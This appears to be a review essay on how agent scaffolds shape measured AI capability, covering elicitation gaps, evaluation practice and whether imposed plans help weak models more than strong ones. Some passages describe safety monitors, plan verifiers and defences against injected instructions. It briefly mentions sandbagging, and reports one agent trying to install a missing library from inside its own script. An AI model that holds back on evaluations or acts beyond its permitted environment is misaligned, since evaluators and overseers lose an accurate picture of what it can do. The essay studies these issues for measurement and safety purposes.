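# Safety scaffolds, weak and strong models, and the measurement of AI capability

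## What a scaffold is and how a capability score depends on it

A scaffold is the software around an AI model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory, action loop and checks. A large language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To cancel an airline booking or repair a program, it needs a scaffold to turn its output into actions, bring back the results and call it again. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Much of the literature calls the scaffold a harness. Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that the two are hard to separate in practice because running systems keep rebuilding the prompt and the tool list.

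A capability evaluation gives an agent a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. AI developers use the results to judge how dangerous a model is, and they mostly state that judgment as a fact about the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack. The company therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

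Yet the tests behind such decisions run the model inside a scaffold, which can change the result considerably. Gertler and colleagues cite a set of mobile-app programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the model hardly mattered. The benchmark's scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows and assembled the final answer by itself, and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for agents running Claude and Kimi. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, describes a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

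### The parts of a scaffold

Gertler and colleagues divide the scaffold into eight parts, which the table applies to an airline's booking agent.

| Part | What it controls | In a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the task divides into steps, their order, when to stop | Look up the booking before cancelling it |
| Context and memory | What the model sees and what carries over between turns | The customer's message, the booking record |
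| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how model output becomes an action | Look-up, cancellation and refund tools |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | The airline's policy in plain language |
| Sandboxing | Reach into files, networks and processes | Access to the booking database only |
| Permission model | Which actions run freely, need approval or never run | Large refunds wait for a supervisor |
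| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on output, logs for diagnosis | Compare the refund with the fare paid |
| Runtime and lifecycle management | Retries, timeouts, checkpoints | Repeat a failed database request |

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) gives a shorter list: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which is a prompt that asks the model to assess its own step. The planning structure matters most for what follows. It is whatever in the scaffold determines how a task is divided, ordered and checked, whether a programmer, a second model or the acting model itself writes the plan. It includes the table's first row and the checks that affect how the work proceeds.

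### One task in three scaffolds

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with a small request, "cancel my reservation and refund me". The airline's policy, simplified, has three rules. Before it cancels, the agent must confirm that the customer has flown none of the flights. It may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The refund amount must come from the reservation record.

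The simplest agent scaffold is a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The standard version is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", where the model alternates written reasoning with actions. On the first turn, the model receives the policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's message, and calls a tool to look up the reservation. The scaffold runs the call and adds the record to the history. On the next turn, the model receives the whole history and may request the flown status. On later turns, it may request the hours since booking, then the cancellation and the refund. The run ends when the model sends the customer a closing message. The model chooses the order of these steps. If it goes straight from the look-up to the cancellation, the scaffold cancels the booking, because the policy is only text in the prompt and nothing enforces it.

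A planner-then-executor scaffold makes two kinds of model call. The planning call receives the request, the policy and the tool descriptions, and returns only a list of steps, such as look up the reservation, confirm that no flight has flown, check the age of the booking, cancel, and refund. Each executing call receives the plan (in stricter designs, only the current step) and the results so far, and returns one tool call. The same model can do both jobs under different prompts. Some versions call the planner again when a step fails, while others run the list to the end. Multi-role scaffolds divide the work further among a planner, several workers and a reviewer. Each role has its own prompt, history and tools, and the scaffold passes messages between them.

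Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, checks a plan before acting on it. Its planner also receives a library of ready-made sub-plans, such as cancelling and refunding, and must return a small program in a restricted language that specifies steps, tool calls and branching conditions. A theorem-proving verifier, which contains no language model, then tests whether every tool call has valid inputs, the plan cannot get stuck, and every possible path through it obeys the policy. One faulty plan in the paper looks up the reservation, checks the 24-hour limit and cancels. The verifier rejects it before any tool has run because it omits the flown-status check, then returns the diagnosis to the planner, which can retry a fixed number of times.

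During execution, Soteria works much like the bare loop, except that each model call also receives a worklist of the remaining steps and their conditions. If the tool reports that the customer booked 26 hours ago, the scaffold deletes the cancellation branch and the worklist shows only the refusal. The model may still propose something else, so a monitor checks every proposed call against the policy and the calls already made. It blocks any violation and returns the reason, and the model can then use the worklist to find another way forward. When the planner runs out of retries, Soteria proceeds with the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for the rest. Both the planning and the monitoring depend on a correct translation of the policy into formal rules, which a language model drafted and the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

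### What the structure is for

Structure in a scaffold can raise performance, make actions checkable, or block forbidden actions. Soteria uses a separate component for each purpose. Its worklist guides the model, its verifier inspects the plan in advance, and its monitor stops individual calls. A scaffold could have any one of these without the others. For example, a to-do list that the model writes and sees on every turn can guide it without blocking any actions. A monitor around a bare loop blocks violations, but the model then has to work out what to do next on its own.

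Checking a plan also catches violations that blocking individual actions cannot. He et al. give the example of a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A filter that judges one action at a time can refuse a bad write but can't ensure that the read follows, while a verifier can, because it examines every path through the plan.

A safety scaffold imposes structure on an agent to make its actions checkable, keep them within what is permitted, or make them resistant to manipulation. For example, if the agent commits to its steps before it opens a customer's attachment, instructions hidden in the attachment are less able to add new steps. These purposes matter for measurement because they affect the capability score in different directions. An attacker would have no use for Soteria's monitor but might well keep its planner, so a tester who removes the whole safety scaffold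 to see what the model can do unhindered may also remove parts that help it.

### The score as a function of three things

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a definition that covers all of these designs. A scaffold is three procedures: one builds the context that the model sees, another executes the model's action and updates the state of the task, and the last decides when to stop. The model contributes only the choice of action given the context. An agent is therefore a pair of model and scaffold, and a scoring rule grades the pair's whole run. Averaged over a set of tasks, the result is

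S(model, scaffold, tasks).

Time limits, token budgets, the test environment and the scoring rule also affect the score, and S takes them as fixed. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how the interpretation of a score depends on what varies. Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same scaffold, the gap supports a claim about how the models compare in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold tuned to it, the gap is between two complete products, and the models' share of it cannot be isolated. The scaffold can even change which ability is tested. According to *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an open-ended task tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a heavily scaffolded version tests whether it can carry the method out.

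Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it can reach in a test. The elicitation gap is what the tested scaffold leaves on the table:

elicitation gap = S(model, best available scaffold, tasks) − S(model, tested scaffold, tasks).

The best scaffold has to be found by trial and is not necessarily the most elaborate. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside a product scaffold with subagents than without that scaffold. Even the best single scaffold doesn't show everything a model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds around GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 300 software issues. The model solved 147 issues in the strongest scaffold and 184 in at least one of the five. Some of the difference may be luck, since five attempts in one scaffold would also solve more issues than a single attempt. Still, an attacker who can try several scaffolds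 on one target has a success rate closer to the higher figure.

### Capability, propensity and the upper estimate

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. If a booking agent checks the flown status in 70 runs out of 100, it evidently can check it, and the other 30 runs are evidence about its propensity to skip the step. Ordinary scores mix the two. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensities such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is displaying it successfully. Success in a fair test demonstrates competence,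 but failure could mean that the model lacked the ability, that the scaffold interfered, or that the model held back, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to give an upper estimate, because an attacker chooses the scaffold and can keep improving it after the model's release. OpenAI therefore aims to approximate everything an adversary could extract, using the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this and adds that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

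Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers put as much effort into drawing out a model's capabilities as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. Testers can also go too far, and METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous autonomy, warned in its 2024 guidelines that an evaluator who wrongly dismisses real failures as spurious will overestimate the model.

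A propensity evaluation measures how the agent behaves in the scaffold that people will actually use, so an upper estimate is the wrong target. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires elicitation to match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. These two requirements call for different tests when the expected use includes a safety scaffold.

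### The claim about weak and strong models

The claim at issue is that imposed planning helps weak models and constrains strong ones. In terms of S, a weak model should score higher with the plan than in a bare loop, and a strong model lower. The scaffold-model interaction puts the contrast into one number:

interaction = [S(strong, plan) − S(strong, bare)] − [S(weak, plan) − S(weak, bare)],

with the same tasks throughout. Wang and colleagues split each score into an overall mean, a model effect, a scaffold effect, an interaction term and run-to-run noise. In the subtraction above the mean, the models' general ability and the scaffolds' average merit all cancel. What remains, apart from noise, is how well each scaffold suits each model.

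A negative interaction is necessary for the claim but does not establish it. In an invented example, a plan lifts a weak model from 30% to 45%. If the strong model falls from 70% to 65%, the interaction is −20 points and the claim holds. If the strong model rises from 70% to 75%, the interaction is still negative, at −10, but the plan has helped the strong model rather than constrained it. Scores near the limits can produce the same pattern. A model at 95% cannot gain 15 points, and this ceiling can be mistaken for a lack of benefit. A floor has the reverse effect when a model scores so close to zero that no plan helps it.

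In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered a related prediction, that more capable models would be less sensitive to their scaffold, and rejected it based on the data. But sensitivity measures only the size of a scaffold's effect, not whether it helps or hurts, so a strong model that loses 15 points with a plan is as sensitive as a weak model that gains 15.

"Weak" and "strong" describe a model relative to a set of tasks. The same model may be strong at handling cancellation requests and weak at week-long research projects. Strength can be measured by the model's score in the bare loop. But if the same runs also serve as the baseline for measuring the gain from a scaffold, a model that did badly in them by chance will look weak and will also appear to gain more from the scaffold. Ranking the models on separate runs or tasks avoids this problem.

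## How an imposed plan helps a weak model

A long task is harder for a model than its steps are separately, because at every turn the model also has to remember the goal, recall what it has done, choose the next step and notice problems. An imposed plan moves part of this work into the scaffold, so a model that does the work badly has the most to gain.

### What the plan takes over

The plan can shorten the context the model receives at each call. A bare loop sends the whole history every time, and after thirty turns most of it is irrelevant to the next action. A scaffold that tracks the current subtask can send only what that subtask needs. A call to calculate an airline refund, for example, needs the fare and the refund rule but not the baggage policy. If small models lose track of long inputs sooner than large ones, they benefit more from the shorter context.

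A fixed order of steps removes choices that the model might get wrong. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a restaurant before confirming when the flight lands, and then has to backtrack.

A check between steps stops an error before later steps build on it. If the agent copies the wrong departure date into its notes, every later search returns the wrong flights, and the final itinerary may still look correct. The check can be ordinary code, a second model call or a person.

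Catching an error helps little unless the scaffold lets the model try again, preferably with an explanation of what failed. Retries fix slips, but they don't help with a step the model doesn't know how to carry out, because the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

Finally, the plan contains its writer's knowledge, such as which data source to trust or which strategy solves a certain kind of puzzle. This knowledge replaces some of the model's work, whereas shorter context, ordering, checks and retries only reorganise it. A model that writes its own plan within a safety scaffold doesn't get this outside help.

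### An illustration with ten steps

The following numbers are invented. A task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It finishes the task 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% of the time. Now the scaffold adds a check that catches half of the failures and allows one retry. A step succeeds if the first attempt succeeds, or if the attempt fails, the check catches it and the retry succeeds:

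0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.945.

The table compares this model with a stronger and a weaker one under the same check.

| Success per step | Whole task | Success per step with check and retry | Whole task with check and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 94.5% | 56.8% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

The model at 90% per step gains about 22 points and the model at 99% gains fewer than five. The scaffold-model interaction is therefore about −17 points, although the check constrains neither model. The stronger model makes fewer errors for the check to catch, so almost any useful check would have this effect on these two models. The 50% row shows that a model that fails half its steps hardly benefits. Models in the middle gain the most.

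Real scores can follow the same pattern. In *Learning by Doing*, a company's evaluation of its own product, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) turned successful runs of Claude Opus 5.5 into written procedures and gave them to weaker models. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the procedures raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 68.5% to 87.3% at low reasoning effort, but only from 91.4% to 96.6% at maximum effort. On harder banking tasks, the same model started at 13.1% at low effort and 38.9% at maximum effort, and the gains were closer together, at 8.5 and 5.2 points. Much of the difference between the two AppWorld gains may therefore be due to the 100% ceiling on scores.

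### ProcLLM and hierarchical task networks

ProcLLM, the system that Hsiao and colleagues built, combines all five mechanisms. Its plan is a hierarchical task network, a structure developed over several decades of research on automated planning. The network contains complex tasks, which the system must break down, and primitive tasks, which the agent can carry out directly. A method names a complex task and lists, in order, the subtasks that replace it. In the travel example, "process user request" becomes "understand user request", "choose a departing flight", "choose a returning flight" and "choose an accommodation". Another method splits "choose a departing flight" into learning how the flight-search tool works and writing a suitable flight into the notes. Methods can also have preconditions, but ProcLLM leaves these empty. For each task, ProcLLM adds a description of the intended effect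 and a list of the files that show whether the agent achieved it.

The algorithm keeps the outstanding tasks in an ordered list. It looks for a method that matches the first task, puts that method's subtasks at the front, and repeats this until no method matches the first task. The acting model then receives that task, its intended effect, the agent's notes, the last response, the last ten commands and the output of the latest command. It doesn't receive the rest of the history. It outputs one of four actions: read a file, overwrite a file, append to a file, or request verification.

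A request for verification triggers a separate model call that receives only the intended effect and the relevant files. If this verifier passes the work, ProcLLM removes the task from the list and expands the next one. Otherwise the task stays at the top of the list, and the verifier's feedback goes into the next prompt. The run ends when the list is empty or after 100 cycles, so the model can retry a step many times.

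Hsiao and colleagues express the expected benefit as an inequality. Dividing a task into subtasks κ₀ to κₙ₋₁ raises the success rate if

P(full task) < P(κ₀) × P(κ₁) × … × P(κₙ₋₁).

The right-hand side is a product of probabilities, like the ten-step calculation, so division alone guarantees nothing. The subtasks have to become easier. The researchers suppose that they do, because a focused context C′ makes the model more likely to choose the correct action a than the full context C does:

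P(a | C′) > P(a | C).

They offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments measure finished work rather than the probability of single actions. The argument also assumes that success on a subtask depends only on its preconditions, not on how the agent met them. This assumption holds only to the extent that the verifier is reliable. If the verifier accepts a flight on the wrong date, the agent starts the hotel step wrongly assuming that the flight is correct.

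The researchers tested the system on four benchmarks. Travel Planning has 43 requests for two flights and a hotel in one city. In Recipe Generator, the agent writes code around two look-up functions to find a dish that the user can make from a list of ingredients. In Blocks World, the agent must find a sequence of moves that rearranges three to nine stacked blocks. In Unit Movement, the agent must surround a location on a map by placing enough units at three neighbouring locations. In the baseline, the agent has a single task that describes the finished result. The table gives the success rates that are stated as numbers in the paper.

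| Benchmark | Model | No network | Hand-coded network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planning, first flight | Nemotron-70b | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 81.4% |
| Travel Planning, both flights | Nemotron-70b | 0% | 41.9% |
| | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 60.5% |
| Travel Planning, flights and hotel | Nemotron-70b | 0% | 11.6% |
| | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 39.5% |
| Recipe Generator (20 problems) | Nemotron-70b | 50% | 80% |
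| | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 25% |
| Blocks World, as problems grow | GPT-oss-120b | below 5% | 70% |

The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions. On Blocks World, GPT-oss-20b with a hand-coded network clearly beat GPT-oss-120b without one and often came close to the larger model with the network. It also beat the unaided larger model on Unit Movement with ten units in each group and six needed at each location. On Travel Planning and Recipe Generator, the 70b model with a network beat the 120b model without one.

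However, size is a poor measure of strength here. On Recipe Generator, Nemotron-70b scored 50% without any network, twice what GPT-oss-120b scored with one. The researchers had added Nemotron-70b because its training emphasised coding.

The results only partly support Hsiao and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models benefit more. On the full travel task, the network added 39.5 points for the 120b model and 11.6 for the 70b model. Once both flights were right, the larger model also found a suitable hotel 65% of the time, compared with 28% for the smaller one. On Blocks World and Unit Movement, the network slowed the larger model's decline more than the smaller model's as the problems grew. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the 20b model ran into context-length limits that the network doesn't address.

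The baseline also fails because the agent sees only the latest output, so it must take notes or forget what it has read. Nemotron takes notes unprompted, but GPT-oss-120b often alternates between rereading the request and the problem description until it runs out of cycles. The network fixes this by making note-taking an explicit task, and adding the notes to the stated goal reportedly also helps on problems such as Blocks World. An ordinary bare loop would not create the problem because it keeps the whole history. Some of the improvement therefore comes from fixing a poor match between the model and this scaffold's memory, and the gain over a standard ReAct agent might be much smaller.

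### Networks written by people and by a model

To compare model-written networks with hand-coded ones, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write networks for Blocks World and Unit Movement. They gave it the problem description, instructions about the agent's actions and two sample entries. Its networks beat the baseline but had mixed results against the hand-coded ones. The researchers attribute the mixed results to a lack of specificity.

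The 2025 preprint of the same paper prints the networks in full, so they can be compared. The hand-coded network for Blocks World includes the task "unstack all blocks", which is the first half of a strategy that solves any such puzzle: put every block on the table, then build the required stack from the bottom up. This wastes moves, but the benchmark accepts any correct solution. Gemini's network is similar but clears only the misplaced blocks before building. In the hand-coded network for Unit Movement, the agent forms three groups and moves them one at a time, which matches how the researchers' program had placed the units. Gemini's network leaves the strategy to the acting model, in a step called "plan strategy". Even a full network guides the agent without confining it. In one run, the agent found that a Python library was missing and tried to install it from inside its own script.

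### Scaffolds that stronger models build for a weaker one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a strong model write the whole scaffold. The scaffold was meant to help GPT-5.4-mini answer four sets of theory-of-mind questions, which are about what people in a story know, believe or want. Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers, a way to call GPT-5.4-mini and a coding environment. It could put anything into the scaffold, test it on the samples and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

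GPT-5.4-mini alone scored 0.488 on average. Across 57 scaffolds it averaged 0.763, an uplift of 0.275, and every scaffold improved on the baseline. The best one, by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912. That is above the 0.619 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a scaffold, but below the 0.939 that GPT-5.4-mini reached in a scaffold that human researchers designed.

All 57 scaffolds forced the answer into a format that the grader could read, and 54 sent each question to a procedure specific to its benchmark. Forty-five had special handling for negated questions, such as which option is least likely, and 31 had a solver, which is ordinary code that works out some answers by itself. Only seven added a verification pass, and those averaged 0.679, against 0.775 for the rest. With so few cases, the gap may reflect which builders chose verification more than the effect of verification, but it is a reason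 not to assume that any added check will work like the one in the ten-step illustration.

Scaffolds that answered more questions in code, without calling GPT-5.4-mini's own reasoning, tended to score higher. Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between accuracy and the share of questions answered this way, in the runs whose logs recorded how each answer was produced. One scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 answered almost every question in code and scored 0.879. Such heavy use of code was not essential, since a scaffold by Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.870 while answering 46% of questions in code.

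The approach worked best on questions that a rule could answer. In BigToM, one of the four sets, many answers depend on whether a character saw a change, and code can often determine this from the text. The approach helped less on questions that are hard to reduce to a rule. Among the eight strongest scaffolds, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 0.999 for simple factual questions to 0.700 for questions that nested four beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan believes. Inferring a person's goal from ambiguous actions also remained difficult, with an accuracy of 0.68 on the hardest type. More rounds of testing on the samples barely changed the final score.

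With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.262, while the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 0.761, gained 0.110. Qian and colleagues explain this by headroom, the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, which correlates with the gain at 0.75. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because headroom and gain are both calculated from the baseline. If the scaffold's code answers the questions by itself, any two models in it get the same score, so the one with the lower baseline must gain more, and the interaction equals the baseline gap with a minus sign. The interaction then carries no information about how well the plan suits either model.

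### Whose competence the score measures

Only part of the rise from 0.488 to 0.912 reflects a capability of GPT-5.4-mini that the plain test missed. When the model works out the right answer but writes it in a form that the grader can't read, a scaffold that corrects the format lets the score reflect what the model can do. Qian and colleagues describe scaffolding in general as recovering ability that the model has but doesn't reliably use. But in runs where code settles practically every question, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with a far worse model would hardly change the result, so their other description, of the builder as a "compiler of task competence", fits these runs better.

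Keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold's builder gives an idea of how much the builder contributes to the score. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.563 in scaffolds built by Grok 0.1 and 0.875 in those built by GPT-5.5. In scaffolds built by Claude Opus 4.7, it scored 0.711 when the builder used low reasoning effort and 0.856 when it used extra-high. GPT-5.4-mini also built scaffolds for itself and gained 0.217 in one coding environment and 0.168 in another, compared with 0.266 and 0.314 with other builders. These self-built gains are a reasonable estimate of what the model can contribute unaided, although, like the other builders, it had the labelled samples to learn from.

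Studies of written procedures better isolate the effect of the author's knowledge, because an agent can read a procedure without a scaffold enforcing its order or checking its steps. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents procedures written by human experts for 87 tasks in fields such as natural science, finance and cybersecurity. The procedures raised the average pass rate across 18 pairs of model and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of these pairs, the agents were also tested with procedures they wrote themselves before starting. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no procedure, whereas the experts' procedures raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because agents sometimes never opened the procedures they had written, and writing them used up effort that could have gone into the task.

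Editing by models can also destroy the value of an expert's text. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), six models rewrote expert procedures without learning whether the changes helped. Scores on the SkillsBench tasks had fallen by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty, to about the level reached with no procedures. However, *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that model-written procedures often beat handcrafted ones on workplace tasks. In that study, the scaffold put the text in a single prompt, so the agent could not overlook it. Models can evidently write useful plans themselves under some conditions.

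Sometimes the plan contains facts that skill cannot replace. In the banking tasks that Chalef and colleagues used, some tools had names with numeric suffixes that an agent could not guess and had to find in a knowledge base. The procedures from Claude Opus 5.5's runs included those names. The weaker models also repeated the tasks Opus had attempted, and most of their improvement came on the ones it had solved. Reusing procedures like this is a realistic way to save money on recurring work, but it shows little about what the weaker models could do on a new task.

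The model's own ability still matters when it is given a plan. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), an expert procedure raised a small model's score from 26.7% to 42.5%, while a large model with the same text reached 64.2%. A model also has to be good enough to use the plan. The weakest model that Li and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points, the least of all. *Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025), a company paper, tested a prompt that made models compare their claims with a source document before answering. The prompt alone had no statistically significant effect on small models, but a 3.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 17.7 points after the company trained it to follow the routine.

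A tester can attribute a scaffolded score to the model alone only by showing that the model could have written the plan, or that the plan contained nothing specific to the solution. Even if neither is true, the score may matter for risk, because an attacker who obtains a good plan needs only a model that can follow it.

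## How an imposed plan can hold back a strong model

A plan helps a model because some decisions are already made, but it is a disadvantage whenever the model would have made better ones itself. A strong model often would, because it can react to what it finds as it works, while the plan's author had to guess what the model would find.

### The ten steps with some wrong plans

In the ten-step illustration, the check and retry helped every model because they never made a solvable task unsolvable. Suppose the scaffold also imposes a plan that makes one task in ten unsolvable, perhaps by omitting a necessary step. Every model then fails those tasks, so every scaffolded score falls by a tenth.

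| Success per step | Bare loop | Check and retry | Check, retry and imposed plan | Change from bare loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 56.8% | 51.1% | about +16 points |
| 99% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 85.6% | about −5 points |

The scaffold now helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one, as the claim requires, and the interaction is about −21 points. The stronger model gains so little from the check that it loses overall once the plan rules out more than about 5% of tasks. The weaker model breaks even at about 39%.

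These numbers assume that both models receive the same plans, that the agent cannot depart from a plan or replace it, and that the ruled-out tasks are no harder than the rest. Relaxing these assumptions can remove the harm. If replanning makes half of the ruled-out tasks solvable again, the stronger model scores 90.3%, almost the same as its bare-loop score. If the model instead writes its own plans and gets only one in fifty wrong, it scores 93.2% and the scaffold helps it. In practice, the scaffold's effect depends on how often a plan rules out the solution and whether the agent can recover.

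### Committing before the facts are known

A plan written before the first action depends on guesses about what the agent will find. For example, it may include exporting a file from a menu that the installed version of the program doesn't have. Some safety scaffolds, including the security design CaMeL, require the agent to commit to a plan early so that text it reads later cannot add steps.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests a scaffold of this type, COBRA, on 361 desktop tasks. GPT-5 plans without seeing the screen, and a smaller vision model, OpenCUA, handles the interaction. Compared with running the same OpenCUA model in a ReAct loop, COBRA raised completion by 8.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter version but by only 2.5 points for the 32-billion version. The smaller version did at least as well with COBRA as with ReAct in every application.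 The larger one improved in five, including Writer and VS Code, but did worse in Chrome, Calc and Thunderbird. The paper suggests that blind planning may prevent a more capable model from using strategies it would otherwise discover. The interaction between scaffold and model strength is therefore negative, but the larger model still gained overall, whereas the claim predicts harm.

Committing to a plan early does little harm when the tools behave predictably. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from databases and Wikipedia. The agent either chose one tool call at a time or wrote a complete plan and replaced it only when a call failed. Accuracy was similar in most comparisons. The largest differences favoured the complete plan and came from Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models the researchers class as frontier reasoning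 models. On one database benchmark, it scored 84.5% with complete plans and 69.1% step by step.

The step-by-step agent often got stuck, repeating an identical tool call in 29.3% of those questions, compared with 1.9% under complete plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan pushes the model to reconsider its strategy. They add that many earlier studies tested complete plans without any replanning, which made planning ahead look more brittle than it has to be. They limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and expect step-by-step work to keep its advantage where the agent has to explore.

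### Plans that cannot loop or branch

A plan can also fail because its format cannot express the solution. In the experiments by Otani and colleagues, a plan is a list of tool calls in which later calls can use the results of earlier ones. This format is enough to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The calls look up Google and Instagram, follow the link from Instagram to its parent, and compare the two employee counts, so the model doesn't need to know the parent's name in advance.

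The list cannot express "keep searching until you find a figure" or "if this source has no figure, try another". The scaffold works around this by requesting a new plan when a call returns no valid result, but a wrong result can also be valid. If the search returns the employee count of another company with the same name, the plan still compares the numbers, and the answer is wrong. In a bare loop, the model at least receives the result before it chooses the next step.

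A more expressive plan language avoids some of these failures. Soteria's plan language has branches, and ordinary program code also has loops. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes letting Claude Opus 4.6 write code that calls tools and filters their outputs, instead of putting every output into the model's context. The model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Shorter context may explain more of this gain than loops or branches do, but in either case the fixed interface had lowered a strong model's score by about 16 points.

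### Information lost between roles

When a scaffold divides a task among several models, each receives only what the others pass on. If an airline agent's planner reads that the customer wants to keep the return flight but writes only "cancel the booking", the executor cancels both flights. A single model with the whole conversation in its context is less likely to make this mistake.

A strong model can also lack information about the model it works with. In *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm in 20 benchmark tasks, with three runs of each. Working alone, it succeeded in 90.0% of runs. When the scaffold let Astra hand any step to a model trained specifically for robot control, success fell to 58.3%. Astra handed over most of the actions, even when the other model's predictions were unreliable. When the specialised model proposed each action and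 Astra revised it, success rose to 96.7%. The specialised model was therefore useful, but Astra could not tell when to rely on it. Wu and colleagues suggest that showing Astra the other model's record of successes and failures might make delegation work.

### A scaffold unlike the one used in training

Developers often train open models on recorded runs from a single scaffold. Another scaffold may divide the work differently or expect tool calls in another format, so the model has to work in an unfamiliar way.

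Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured the effect on coding agents. Their software, also called DCAS, intercepts a scaffold's requests to its usual model and translates them for another model, so the scaffold stays unchanged. They tested models with 30 to 32 billion parameters in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with one attempt per issue. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, while OpenHands spreads planning across its action loop. The fourth scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has about 100 lines of code, accepts only shell commands and has no planning phase. The table gives the percentage of issues solved.

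| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The base models, which lack the additional training on coding runs, vary by fewer points between scaffolds. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that this training causes the gap, and they suspect that the trained models have learned the planning conventions of one scaffold. But the base models also have lower scores, which can't fall by as many points. The score of Qwen3-32B, a base model, is 72% lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, compared with 59% lower for the Nebius model, so the scaffold also matters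 a great deal without the extra training.

The scaffolds also differ in more than their planning conventions. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the model's tool-call format. The other three trained models did worst in mini-swe-agent, which imposes the least planning. The table is therefore good evidence that an unfamiliar scaffold lowers scores, but not that too much planning does.

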